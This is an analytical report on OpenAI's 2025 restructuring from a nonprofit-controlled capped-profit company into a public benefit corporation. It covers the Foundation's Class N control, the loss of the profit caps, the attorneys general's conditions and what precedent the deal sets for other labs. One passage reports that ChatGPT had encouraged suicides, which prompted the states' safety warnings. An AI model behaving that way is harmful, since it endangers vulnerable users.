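# The precedent OpenAI's restructuring set for mission-driven AI labs

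## What OpenAI changed and what kind of precedent it set

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In October 2025 it moved its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a company with ordinary shares. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that company. Investors and employees exchanged older interests, which had limited their profits, for shares, a step OpenAI calls its recapitalization. The attorneys general of Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have opposed the recapitalization in court but chose not to after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, the 2025 agreement.

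Control by a nonprofit was meant to stop OpenAI's owners or managers from abandoning its public mission. For about a year, the company and state officials negotiated over how much of that control should remain. Other AI developers have also declared public missions and adopted legal safeguards for them, and founders, investors, regulators and campaigners elsewhere now look to the result for guidance. How much guidance it can give depends on what happened and what kind of precedent it set.

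### From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit research company that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Donors committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving only $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus cloud computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

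By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They estimated that they would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. So they created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. They also signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles, came ahead of their own returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI also left itself a way out in the announcement by reserving the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

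On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end nonprofit control. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors were willing to back the company but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also had two years to free itself from the nonprofit before the $6.6 billion from its latest funding round would turn into debt, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

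The plan lasted a little over four months. On May 5, 2025, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the profit caps would still go. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice was blunter, writing in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, based on news reports and well before OpenAI published its plan. Both sides had reasons to favor their own version, but they agree that the states' involvement helped to change the plan.

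The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and current and former employees and investors held 47 percent. Microsoft held the rest, about 27 percent, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion when it announced a new contract with Microsoft. Without the most recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

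These percentages are from the day of closing, and new funding rounds can change them. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. Its report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put the Foundation's holdings at the end of that year at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

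The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of stock, Class N, because its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough for control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Class N stock carries the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did at closing but appoints none of the directors. A nonprofit can therefore give up much of its share of the profits and keep the power to choose the board.

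### Four legal terms

A nonprofit may make a profit but may not pay it out to owners. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint, and Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, described it to Engadget as the key characteristic of a nonprofit. OpenAI needed a second company in 2019 because the rule barred the nonprofit from giving investors a return.

A **charitable trust** is a legal duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. A board cannot escape the duty just because it would prefer to do something else. The law does let a nonprofit modify a purpose that has become defunct, but Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget in early 2025 that this would not help OpenAI, because nobody had yet built safe AGI. He also counted control of the company among the nonprofit's most important assets, and doubted that any sum would let the nonprofit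 do its job once it had given up control under the December 2024 plan.

A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Maryland passed the first PBC law in 2010, and Delaware followed a few years later. A PBC can pay dividends like any other company. OpenAI stresses that the form requires it to advance its mission, but the law professors Engadget interviewed thought the requirement weak. OpenAI's purpose of benefiting all of humanity is extremely broad, and Dammann pointed out that a company with a broad enough purpose can defend almost any decision.

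A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and supervises charities on the public's behalf. Charities need this oversight because they have no shareholders, and their beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to act for themselves. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice noted are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. That responsibility extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so Bonta had a say over OpenAI even though it is a Delaware corporation.

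### Why the outcome binds nobody else

To a lawyer, a precedent is a court's decision on a point of law that later courts must follow or at least consider. The recapitalization ended in a negotiated promise by two officials not to object, so it produced no such decision. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan, and the Delaware Office of the Governor called the deal a "settlement" in the title of *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025).

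Under a clause headed "No impact on any other case", the California memorandum's terms apply only to the parties, OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general, and do not determine anyone's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. The memorandum took effect when both sides signed it, without a judge's approval, and a San Francisco court would get involved only if they dispute it. Attorney General Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization on these terms, but he did not find that it was lawful. His promise also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights.

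Another AI developer that wants to reduce a nonprofit's control cannot cite the agreement as proof that the law allows it, nor can an attorney general in another state cite it as proof that the law requires a nonprofit to keep control. Both would have to argue from charity law, which has not settled whether a nonprofit may trade most of its authority over a business for shares and a narrower set of powers.

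A court could have answered part of that question in Musk's lawsuit, but it did not. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his charitable trust claim as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Daily Journal's headline accurately summarizes what the verdict left undecided: *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

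### How it can influence others anyway

Many business practices spread without court rulings. Lawyers copy documents that have worked before, companies plan around what officials have tolerated, and investors and campaigners judge a safeguard by its record. OpenAI's restructuring can influence other labs in each of these ways, though not equally.

**OpenAI's documents can serve as a template.** The statute requires so little of a PBC that protection for its mission depends on the papers each company adopts. Dorff noted of OpenAI's plan, before the states had finished reviewing it, that certificates of incorporation, bylaws and shareholder agreements can contain robust protections for a mission or hardly any. OpenAI's final papers contain several that a founder could borrow, including the special class of stock and a charter clause requiring directors to consider only the mission when they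 decide on safety and security. The signed California memorandum is public, so anyone can read the wording of these protections.

Some details of the arrangement are not public, however. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, found in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, were either loosely defined or set out in a document that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI had also not disclosed the size of the warrant. A founder who copied only the public text would miss some of the parts that make the arrangement work.

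**The restructuring signals what regulators will accept.** Jennings said she had looked for three things: that the public safety mission should come first, undiluted by the company's financial interests; that the nonprofit should keep control; and that it should get fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Any nonprofit planning a similar change now has a checklist from Delaware, where a large part of corporate America is incorporated. It also has some idea of the effort involved, since the review took more than a year and Delaware hired outside counsel and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms.

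At least one prominent politician already presents the deal as a model. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) credits the senator's home state with "setting an example" for companies growing from start-up to multibillion-dollar enterprise. Delaware has an obvious interest in remaining the place where such companies incorporate, so his praise is weak evidence that the terms are good, but it does show that he would be comfortable seeing them used again.

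The outcome gives other labs only a rough idea of how much nonprofit control attorneys general will require. OpenAI dropped a plan that removed nonprofit control altogether after talks with the attorneys general, but went ahead with one that kept the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and a veto over safety. It is unclear what would be acceptable between those two plans, since neither office published a reasoned opinion on what the law demands, and a different attorney general might draw the line elsewhere. The precedent is also limited to certain developers, because the states' leverage came from OpenAI's charitable origins. A developer that began as an ordinary company, or as a PBC with no nonprofit above it, holds no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect in this way.

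For people who will never read the documents, the case is most useful as evidence of how a safeguard holds under pressure. In 2019, OpenAI's leaders wrote nonprofit control into the company's founding papers and told the public that they were committed to the mission "legally and personally". Five years later, the company asked to be released from that control, for much the same reason it had created the capped-profit company. Nonprofit control survived in a reduced form, with the help of state officials who had no part in the original design.

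Observers already disagree about what that is worth. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair claimed that the company has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the press that the deal entrenched an arrangement in which the nonprofit serves at the company's "beck and call" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring*). The same article noted that California and Delaware could return to the matter if OpenAI broke its pledges. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission, and added that how OpenAI carried out the terms might matter more than the terms themselves. That last point seems right. The closing documents record the Foundation's powers, but only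 its later conduct can show whether it uses them when doing so costs the company money.

### Influence and coincidence

Some of the resemblance between OpenAI's corporate structure and those of other AI developers predates its October 2025 restructuring. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman defended the move to a PBC by saying that the form was already standard among AGI developers, such as Anthropic and Musk's xAI. OpenAI was following its competitors in adopting it. A laboratory that becomes a PBC in 2026 may be imitating OpenAI or Anthropic, or doing what its investors' lawyers recommend to any company with a social purpose.

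Better evidence that the recapitalization had influence outside OpenAI would be a charter that borrows OpenAI's distinctive wording, a regulator who invokes Delaware's three tests, or a founder who cites what happened to OpenAI's nonprofit as a reason for a decision. A company's later choice is poor evidence if the company might well have made it anyway.

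## Which nonprofit commitments were undone and which survived

OpenAI had promised to limit its investors' profits, to keep a nonprofit in charge, to put its mission ahead of money, and to help a rival that came close to building safe AGI first. The recapitalization eliminated the financial promises, kept nonprofit control in a narrower form, and left the Charter on OpenAI's website with less legal force.

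The table below draws on OpenAI's documents, the California Attorney General's memorandum and a comparison that Not For Private Gain published after the restructuring closed. The attorneys general could have challenged the whole transaction in court, so the last column mentions them only where they used that leverage to preserve a commitment.

| Commitment | Before | After October 2025 | Who could have refused |
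|---|---|---|---|
| Capped investor returns | First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment; later investors negotiated their own limits | No limit | The nonprofit's board |
| Value above the caps | All of it belonged to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no such claim; it received 26 percent of the shares and a warrant for more | The nonprofit's board, as owner of the claim |
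| Control of the board | The nonprofit's board ran the company | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them; shareholders can also remove some | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general insisted that control stay |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | In safety and security decisions; elsewhere directors balance the two | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general required the safety rule |
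| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right | The nonprofit's board |
| Wording of the mission | To benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (tax filings for 2016 to 2023) | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | The nonprofit's directors; the attorneys general required the company to share the nonprofit's mission |
| The Charter's promises | The company's operating agreement put them ahead of profit | The company must publish the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation does not include it | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general required publication |

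### The profit caps

The cap of 100 times on returns applied only to OpenAI's first outside investors. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor separately and expected later investors to accept lower ones. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-times cap did not apply to it.

When OpenAI announced the caps, TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put $10 million into that first round. This investor could receive at most $1 billion. If the claim grew to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. If the investor's shares in the new company reach $3 billion, the investor keeps it all, and the nonprofit gains only through its own shares.

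Those shares are still worth a great deal, and in some futures they are worth more than the old claim. Consider a much simpler company in which only this investor and the nonprofit have claims. If the company is worth $1 billion, the old rules give the nonprofit nothing, while 26 percent of the shares gives it $260 million. At $3 billion, the old rules give it $2 billion and the shares only $780 million. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 billion. OpenAI's real finances were far more complicated, with many investors under different caps and a small capped stake that the nonprofit held in its own right. But there too, the shares leave the nonprofit better off than the old claim if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse off if it becomes enormously valuable.

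The caps were meant for the case in which OpenAI succeeded enormously. In 2020 Altman said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, 2025). The warrant restores some of this protection, since it gives the Foundation more shares the further the price rises above its target. Not For Private Gain worried that it also gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better.

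Altman told employees in a May 2025 letter that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If he is right, the nonprofit gave up less than it seems, because competition makes such extreme profits unlikely. But then the caps would rarely have cost investors anything either, which makes it harder to explain why they mattered so much. Investors may have disliked the complexity more than the limit itself, because separately negotiated caps make a stake difficult to value or sell. Or they may have thought there was a real chance of hitting the caps.

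The caps may have been weakening before OpenAI abolished them. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If those increases compounded, six of them would have raised a cap of 100 times the investment to almost 299 times. The investor in the example could have kept $2.986 billion of the $3 billion, leaving the nonprofit with $14 million instead of $2 billion. A cap that the company and its investors can renegotiate gives the public much less than the original multiple suggests.

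People also dispute whether a 26 percent stake was fair compensation for the nonprofit's old claim, but outsiders cannot settle this while the terms of the profit caps remain secret.

### Control and the priority of the mission

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors had legal authority over the company's decisions. OpenAI Group now has its own board, and the Foundation's main power is to choose who sits on it. Not For Private Gain called this a significant downgrade.

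The Foundation is also no longer the only body that can dismiss directors. Shareholders can now do so with a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then appoint the replacement. Still, investors can use this power to remove a director they consider too devoted to the mission, and doing so will become easier if new share sales shrink the Foundation's stake.

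A more immediate weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* added that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. The Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors means little because its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves.

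The Foundation can also give up control. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to relinquish that stock. It must notify the attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, which gives the state time to object but no veto.

The restructuring also weakened the rule that put the mission first. The old company's operating agreement stated that its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers assured California that the new company would pursue the mission under nonprofit control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". But the same passage concedes that a public benefit corporation's directors must balance the mission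 against other interests. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a 2025 article in the newsletter *Obsolete*, pointed out the contradiction.

Not For Private Gain had warned that same month that the new directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless the certificate of incorporation created one. The final certificate creates that duty only for safety and security. It covers a decision to halt a dangerous model but apparently not a decision about lobbying. The campaign regretted this limit because a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with its mission when it lobbies.

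OpenAI also gave up its promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. In 2023 Altman told Congress that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded them. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and chosen not to sell it. Microsoft's rights now cover AGI, and the Foundation has no special authority over AGI beyond appointing directors and approving safety decisions.

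### The wording of the mission and the Charter

OpenAI had been rewriting its mission for years before the recapitalization. American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, which the Internal Revenue Service can use to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 through 2024. In 2018 the nonprofit removed the statement that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to its promise to benefit humanity. In the 2024 return it cut the mission to one sentence, removing "safely" and the phrase saying it was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return.

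Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, drew attention to the loss of "safely" and connected it with OpenAI's growing focus on profit. The deletion is weak evidence on its own, because the word had been in that position for only two years and the shorter sentence closely follows the opening of the Charter, which has a separate commitment to long-term safety. The other deletion is stronger evidence. Since its founding, OpenAI had described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return, but it dropped that description from its tax return for the year in which it proposed to end nonprofit control. The public could not read that tax return until November 2025, after the recapitalization had closed.

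The nonprofit's legal purpose had also changed. Under its original certificate of incorporation, filed in 2015, it was to fund AI research and development and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". By 2025 its stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general therefore protected a mission that had already been revised. Their agreement makes the company's mission identical to the nonprofit's, and the Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission and notify California first.

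The Charter is the only commitment whose text survived intact. Its most demanding promise is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the California memorandum requires the company only to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise to assist a rival would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. The certificate does not include it.

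Not For Private Gain (2026) found that in September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, including the promise to stop work if a competitor was ahead, but that the company had given little sign of how it now regards that obligation. Leaving the text online costs OpenAI nothing, while honoring it could cost the company most of its value. The old operating agreement at least warned investors that the Charter's principles took precedence over their profits.

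### What made the changes possible

The nonprofit's board could have refused any of these changes, but it approved the recapitalization unanimously. No other vote inside the nonprofit could have stopped it, because the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California, make the directors the nonprofit's only members. They elect and remove one another, they alone can amend the bylaws, and they vote on changes to the certificate of incorporation. In 2017 the directors were Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark.

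The 2015 certificate declares the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. But a charity can usually sell a building and spend the money on its work, and OpenAI reasoned about the company in much the same way. Its lawyers argued that the nonprofit's main charitable assets were its financial interests in the capped-profit company, so exchanging them for shares would leave the property dedicated to charity in a new form. Dorff, the UCLA law professor, had already doubted that any sum could make up for the loss of control. No court had settled OpenAI's argument, which is why the board's power to approve an exchange mattered so much.

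The board was also weaker than its legal powers implied. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the idea that the employees were protecting their own wealth. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman disagreed, saying that a sale of staff shares was under way and people had millions of dollars at stake. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors who approved the recapitalization knew that staff could defeat a board even when it had the legal authority to act.

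Investors then made the change a condition of their money. OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The first claim is open to doubt, since Bloomberg had reported that more investors wanted to join the October 2024 round than it had room for. The second is supported by the terms of two investments. If the restructuring did not go ahead, the $6.6 billion from that round would turn into debt, and SoftBank would have the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment. By accepting these terms before the attorneys general had finished their review, OpenAI made it very expensive to keep the old structure.

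Investors seem to have cared more about ordinary, uncapped shares than about removing the nonprofit, and the table above closely matches that preference. The best evidence is how they acted after the May 2025 reversal. SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in control, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). Its finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed". At about the same time, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Both descriptions make sense if Taylor was thinking of who appoints the board and SoftBank was thinking of the shares it would receive.

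Finally, few outsiders had standing to challenge the board, so most opponents had to persuade an attorney general to act for them.

### What stopped a full exit

Pressure from the attorneys general was probably the main reason the nonprofit stayed in charge. Former employees, Nobel laureates, and a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups opposed the restructuring plan and encouraged the attorneys general to act.

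OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep some control with the nonprofit. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid OpenAI dismissed as a sham. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, perhaps to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain drew attention to the report because it offers a less flattering explanation of why control survived: a friendly nonprofit that appoints every director can protect a company's managers from its largest shareholders. The takeover threat could explain why the nonprofit kept its power over appointments, but not why directors must ignore profit in safety decisions. The attorneys general required that rule, and it does nothing to keep out a hostile buyer.

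The investors' flexibility also helped. Altman said the revised plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". If SoftBank had insisted on removing the nonprofit entirely, OpenAI would have had to choose between losing the money and fighting two states in court.

### Which conditions another lab would share

Most of the conditions that made the changes possible are common among AI developers. Any lab at the frontier needs more capital than donors will give. OpenAI's lawyers cited plans by Google to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and by Meta to spend up to $65 billion. A lab that raises money on that scale will meet investors who can ask for a simpler structure, and it will be tempted to accept a deadline. Its directors or shareholders can usually amend its governing documents unless the founders gave an outsider a veto. Members of the public seldom have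 the right to sue a company for neglecting its mission, whatever its legal form.

Few other AI labs share the conditions that restrained OpenAI. One was its charitable parent, which gave state attorneys general grounds to intervene. OpenAI's lawyers cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as another company controlled by a nonprofit. Most labs also could not expect a coalition of civic groups to scrutinize a change in their share structure, or a billionaire co-founder to bid for control during the change. A founder who copies OpenAI's 2019 structure without a charity at the top would therefore copy its weaknesses without giving the attorneys general the same leverage.

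### Was the nonprofit bought out, or was the conversion blocked?

Delaware officials presented the outcome as a conversion that the state had prevented. The Delaware Office of the Governor announced that the agreement ensured "OpenAI remains a non-profit", and the Office of Senator Chris Coons welcomed a solution that kept a nonprofit in control. The senator's version is more accurate. The Foundation is still a nonprofit and still appoints the company's directors, a power it would have lost under the December 2024 plan. But the business had been in a for-profit company since 2019, and describing the outcome as a blocked conversion omits the removal of the caps on what that company can pay its investors.

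The opposing view is that OpenAI bought out the nonprofit's rights. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the states to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. "Buyout" fairly describes the loss of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's claim to returns above them, because the nonprofit gave up a financial right for shares and a warrant. It fits the loss of authority over AGI less well, because OpenAI never put a separate price on that authority. It does not fit control of the board, which the attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to keep no matter how many shares OpenAI offered.

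A nonprofit's financial commitments were quite easy to undo once its board and investors agreed and no state objected. Its power to choose who runs the company was much harder to remove, though OpenAI narrowed it. OpenAI kept the text of its written principles, the Charter, but reduced their legal force.

Even the power that survived has not yet been through a stock market listing. In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, disclosed that it had filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself*. At that valuation, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, so new investors had probably already reduced its share. The Foundation still held its Class N stock, but OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the powers attached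 to it would outlast the listing.

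## How two attorneys general won conditions from OpenAI

Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta could sue over the recapitalization, but neither could veto it. California's attorney general can refuse consent when a nonprofit sells a hospital to a for-profit buyer, but no similar law covers a nonprofit that owns an AI company. Still, a lawsuit might have delayed the deal long enough for investors to withdraw billions of dollars, so OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate.

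### Where the states' authority comes from

American attorneys general inherited their power over charities from English common law, according to *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), a handbook from the National Association of Attorneys General. English courts enforced gifts for churches and the poor, and the attorney general represented the Crown in those courts. In the United States, this power covers nonprofit corporations as well as trusts.

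In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts". It reasoned that charities would face constant litigation if any possible beneficiary could sue. The industrialist Howard Hughes had founded the institute, a medical research charity, and controlled it alone until he died in 1976 without naming a successor. A committee then took over and amended the charity's certificate to give itself his powers. The administrator of Hughes's estate sued together with Delaware's attorney general, but the court dismissed the administrator from the case.

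The rule makes enforcement depend heavily on one official's willingness to act.

Delaware does little to help its attorney general find out about a deal. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no state rule requiring a charity to report a sale of its assets. In California, section 5913 of the Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of "all or substantially all of its assets" outside its usual activities. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75 percent of the charity's assets by value, and a charity cannot avoid it by splitting one deal into several. The notice must also disclose any opposition the charity knows of or expects.

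California's broader authority comes from its charity supervision act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. The California Attorney General's memorandum cites sections 12582.1 and 12588 for authority over nonprofits from other states. OpenAI did not fully concede this authority. In May 2025 its lawyers mentioned but did not press arguments about the scope of Bonta's authority and about the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of a company's home state governs how it runs itself. They wrote that these questions were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices. If talks had failed, OpenAI could have argued that only Delaware law applied.

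Hospitals face much stricter rules. Section 5914 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company. Under section 5915, the attorney general has 90 days to consent, refuse or impose conditions, with one possible extension of 45 days, and holds public meetings during the review. Delaware has its own conversion law for nonprofit healthcare entities, which gives the Court of Chancery a role. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that California's health statute did not apply to the company. If a similar law had covered AI labs, Bonta could have refused the deal without suing, and the public could have commented on its terms before he decided.

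### Why the threat of a lawsuit carried weight

It is unclear who would have won in court. Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025 that OpenAI's directors owed a special duty to the public, and that giving up control of the company would exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. The campaign cited Delaware legal authority that a deal does not bind a charity if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose, even if disinterested directors approved it. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had diverted the nonprofit's charitable assets to private use. By then OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, which removed the states' best argument.

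But OpenAI's investors had set deadlines for the restructuring. By September 2025, about $19 billion in funding depended on it, according to SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California Due to Investigation* (2025), which summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report. Even a suit that a state eventually lost could have cost OpenAI that money if it lasted past the deadlines.

The attorneys general also had reasons to avoid court. Losing could have weakened their authority over other charities, and winning might have made them responsible for a financial crisis at one of the country's most valuable companies. By settling, both sides avoided a ruling on what charity law required.

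### From the first letters to the closing

Jennings's opening letter in October 2024 asked to review any transaction before OpenAI completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). On December 6, a California deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, according to CalMatters (2025). He cited the clause in OpenAI's founding papers that dedicates those assets to charity, and asked for an answer by January 8.

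California may have started investigating before Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half". Counting back from October 2025 puts its start in spring 2024, months before Reuters reported the restructuring plan.

Others pressed the states to go further. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could use a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to block the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued and give them to charities independent of OpenAI.

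OpenAI's reversal on May 5 gave the states part of what they wanted. Ten days later, its lawyers wrote to Bonta that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to approve any sale or change of mission. They also promised the nonprofit access to the company's technology and staff. They did not offer a rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, directors who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, annual public reports, or advance notice to the states. OpenAI agreed to all four between May and October, so these conditions are the clearest evidence of what the attorneys general gained after the company had conceded control to the nonprofit.

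The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, after meeting with the company's legal team, they warned of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Their letter, quoted in the newsletter *Obsolete*, followed reports that the chatbot had encouraged suicides. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and promised that both offices would enforce this. This was an ambitious use of charity law because it treated a harmful product as a possible breach of the nonprofit's purpose. On October 27, the day it reached its agreement with California, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress.

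OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13. It closed the deal on October 28, eighteen days after the first notice and two days sooner than section 5913 allows without a written waiver. The memorandum does not mention that section. Bonta may have waived the remaining days, or his office may have thought the rule did not apply to a Delaware corporation.

### What OpenAI agreed to

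California's terms are in a memorandum between Bonta and the nonprofit, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every California term. The main exceptions concern OpenAI's presence in California.

The table compares the principal terms with the rules for an ordinary Delaware PBC.

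| Subject | The 2025 agreement | An ordinary PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The same as the Foundation's, which must approve any change | Any public benefit the company names |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance the mission with shareholders' and other interests |
| Release of a model | A committee of the Foundation can halt it | The company's own board and managers decide |
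| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints them | Shareholders elect them |
| Independent directors | A majority of the board, and every member of three key committees | No requirement |
| Reports on the mission | Public, at least once a year | No duty to publish |
| Major changes | 21 days' notice to the states | No special notice to the states |

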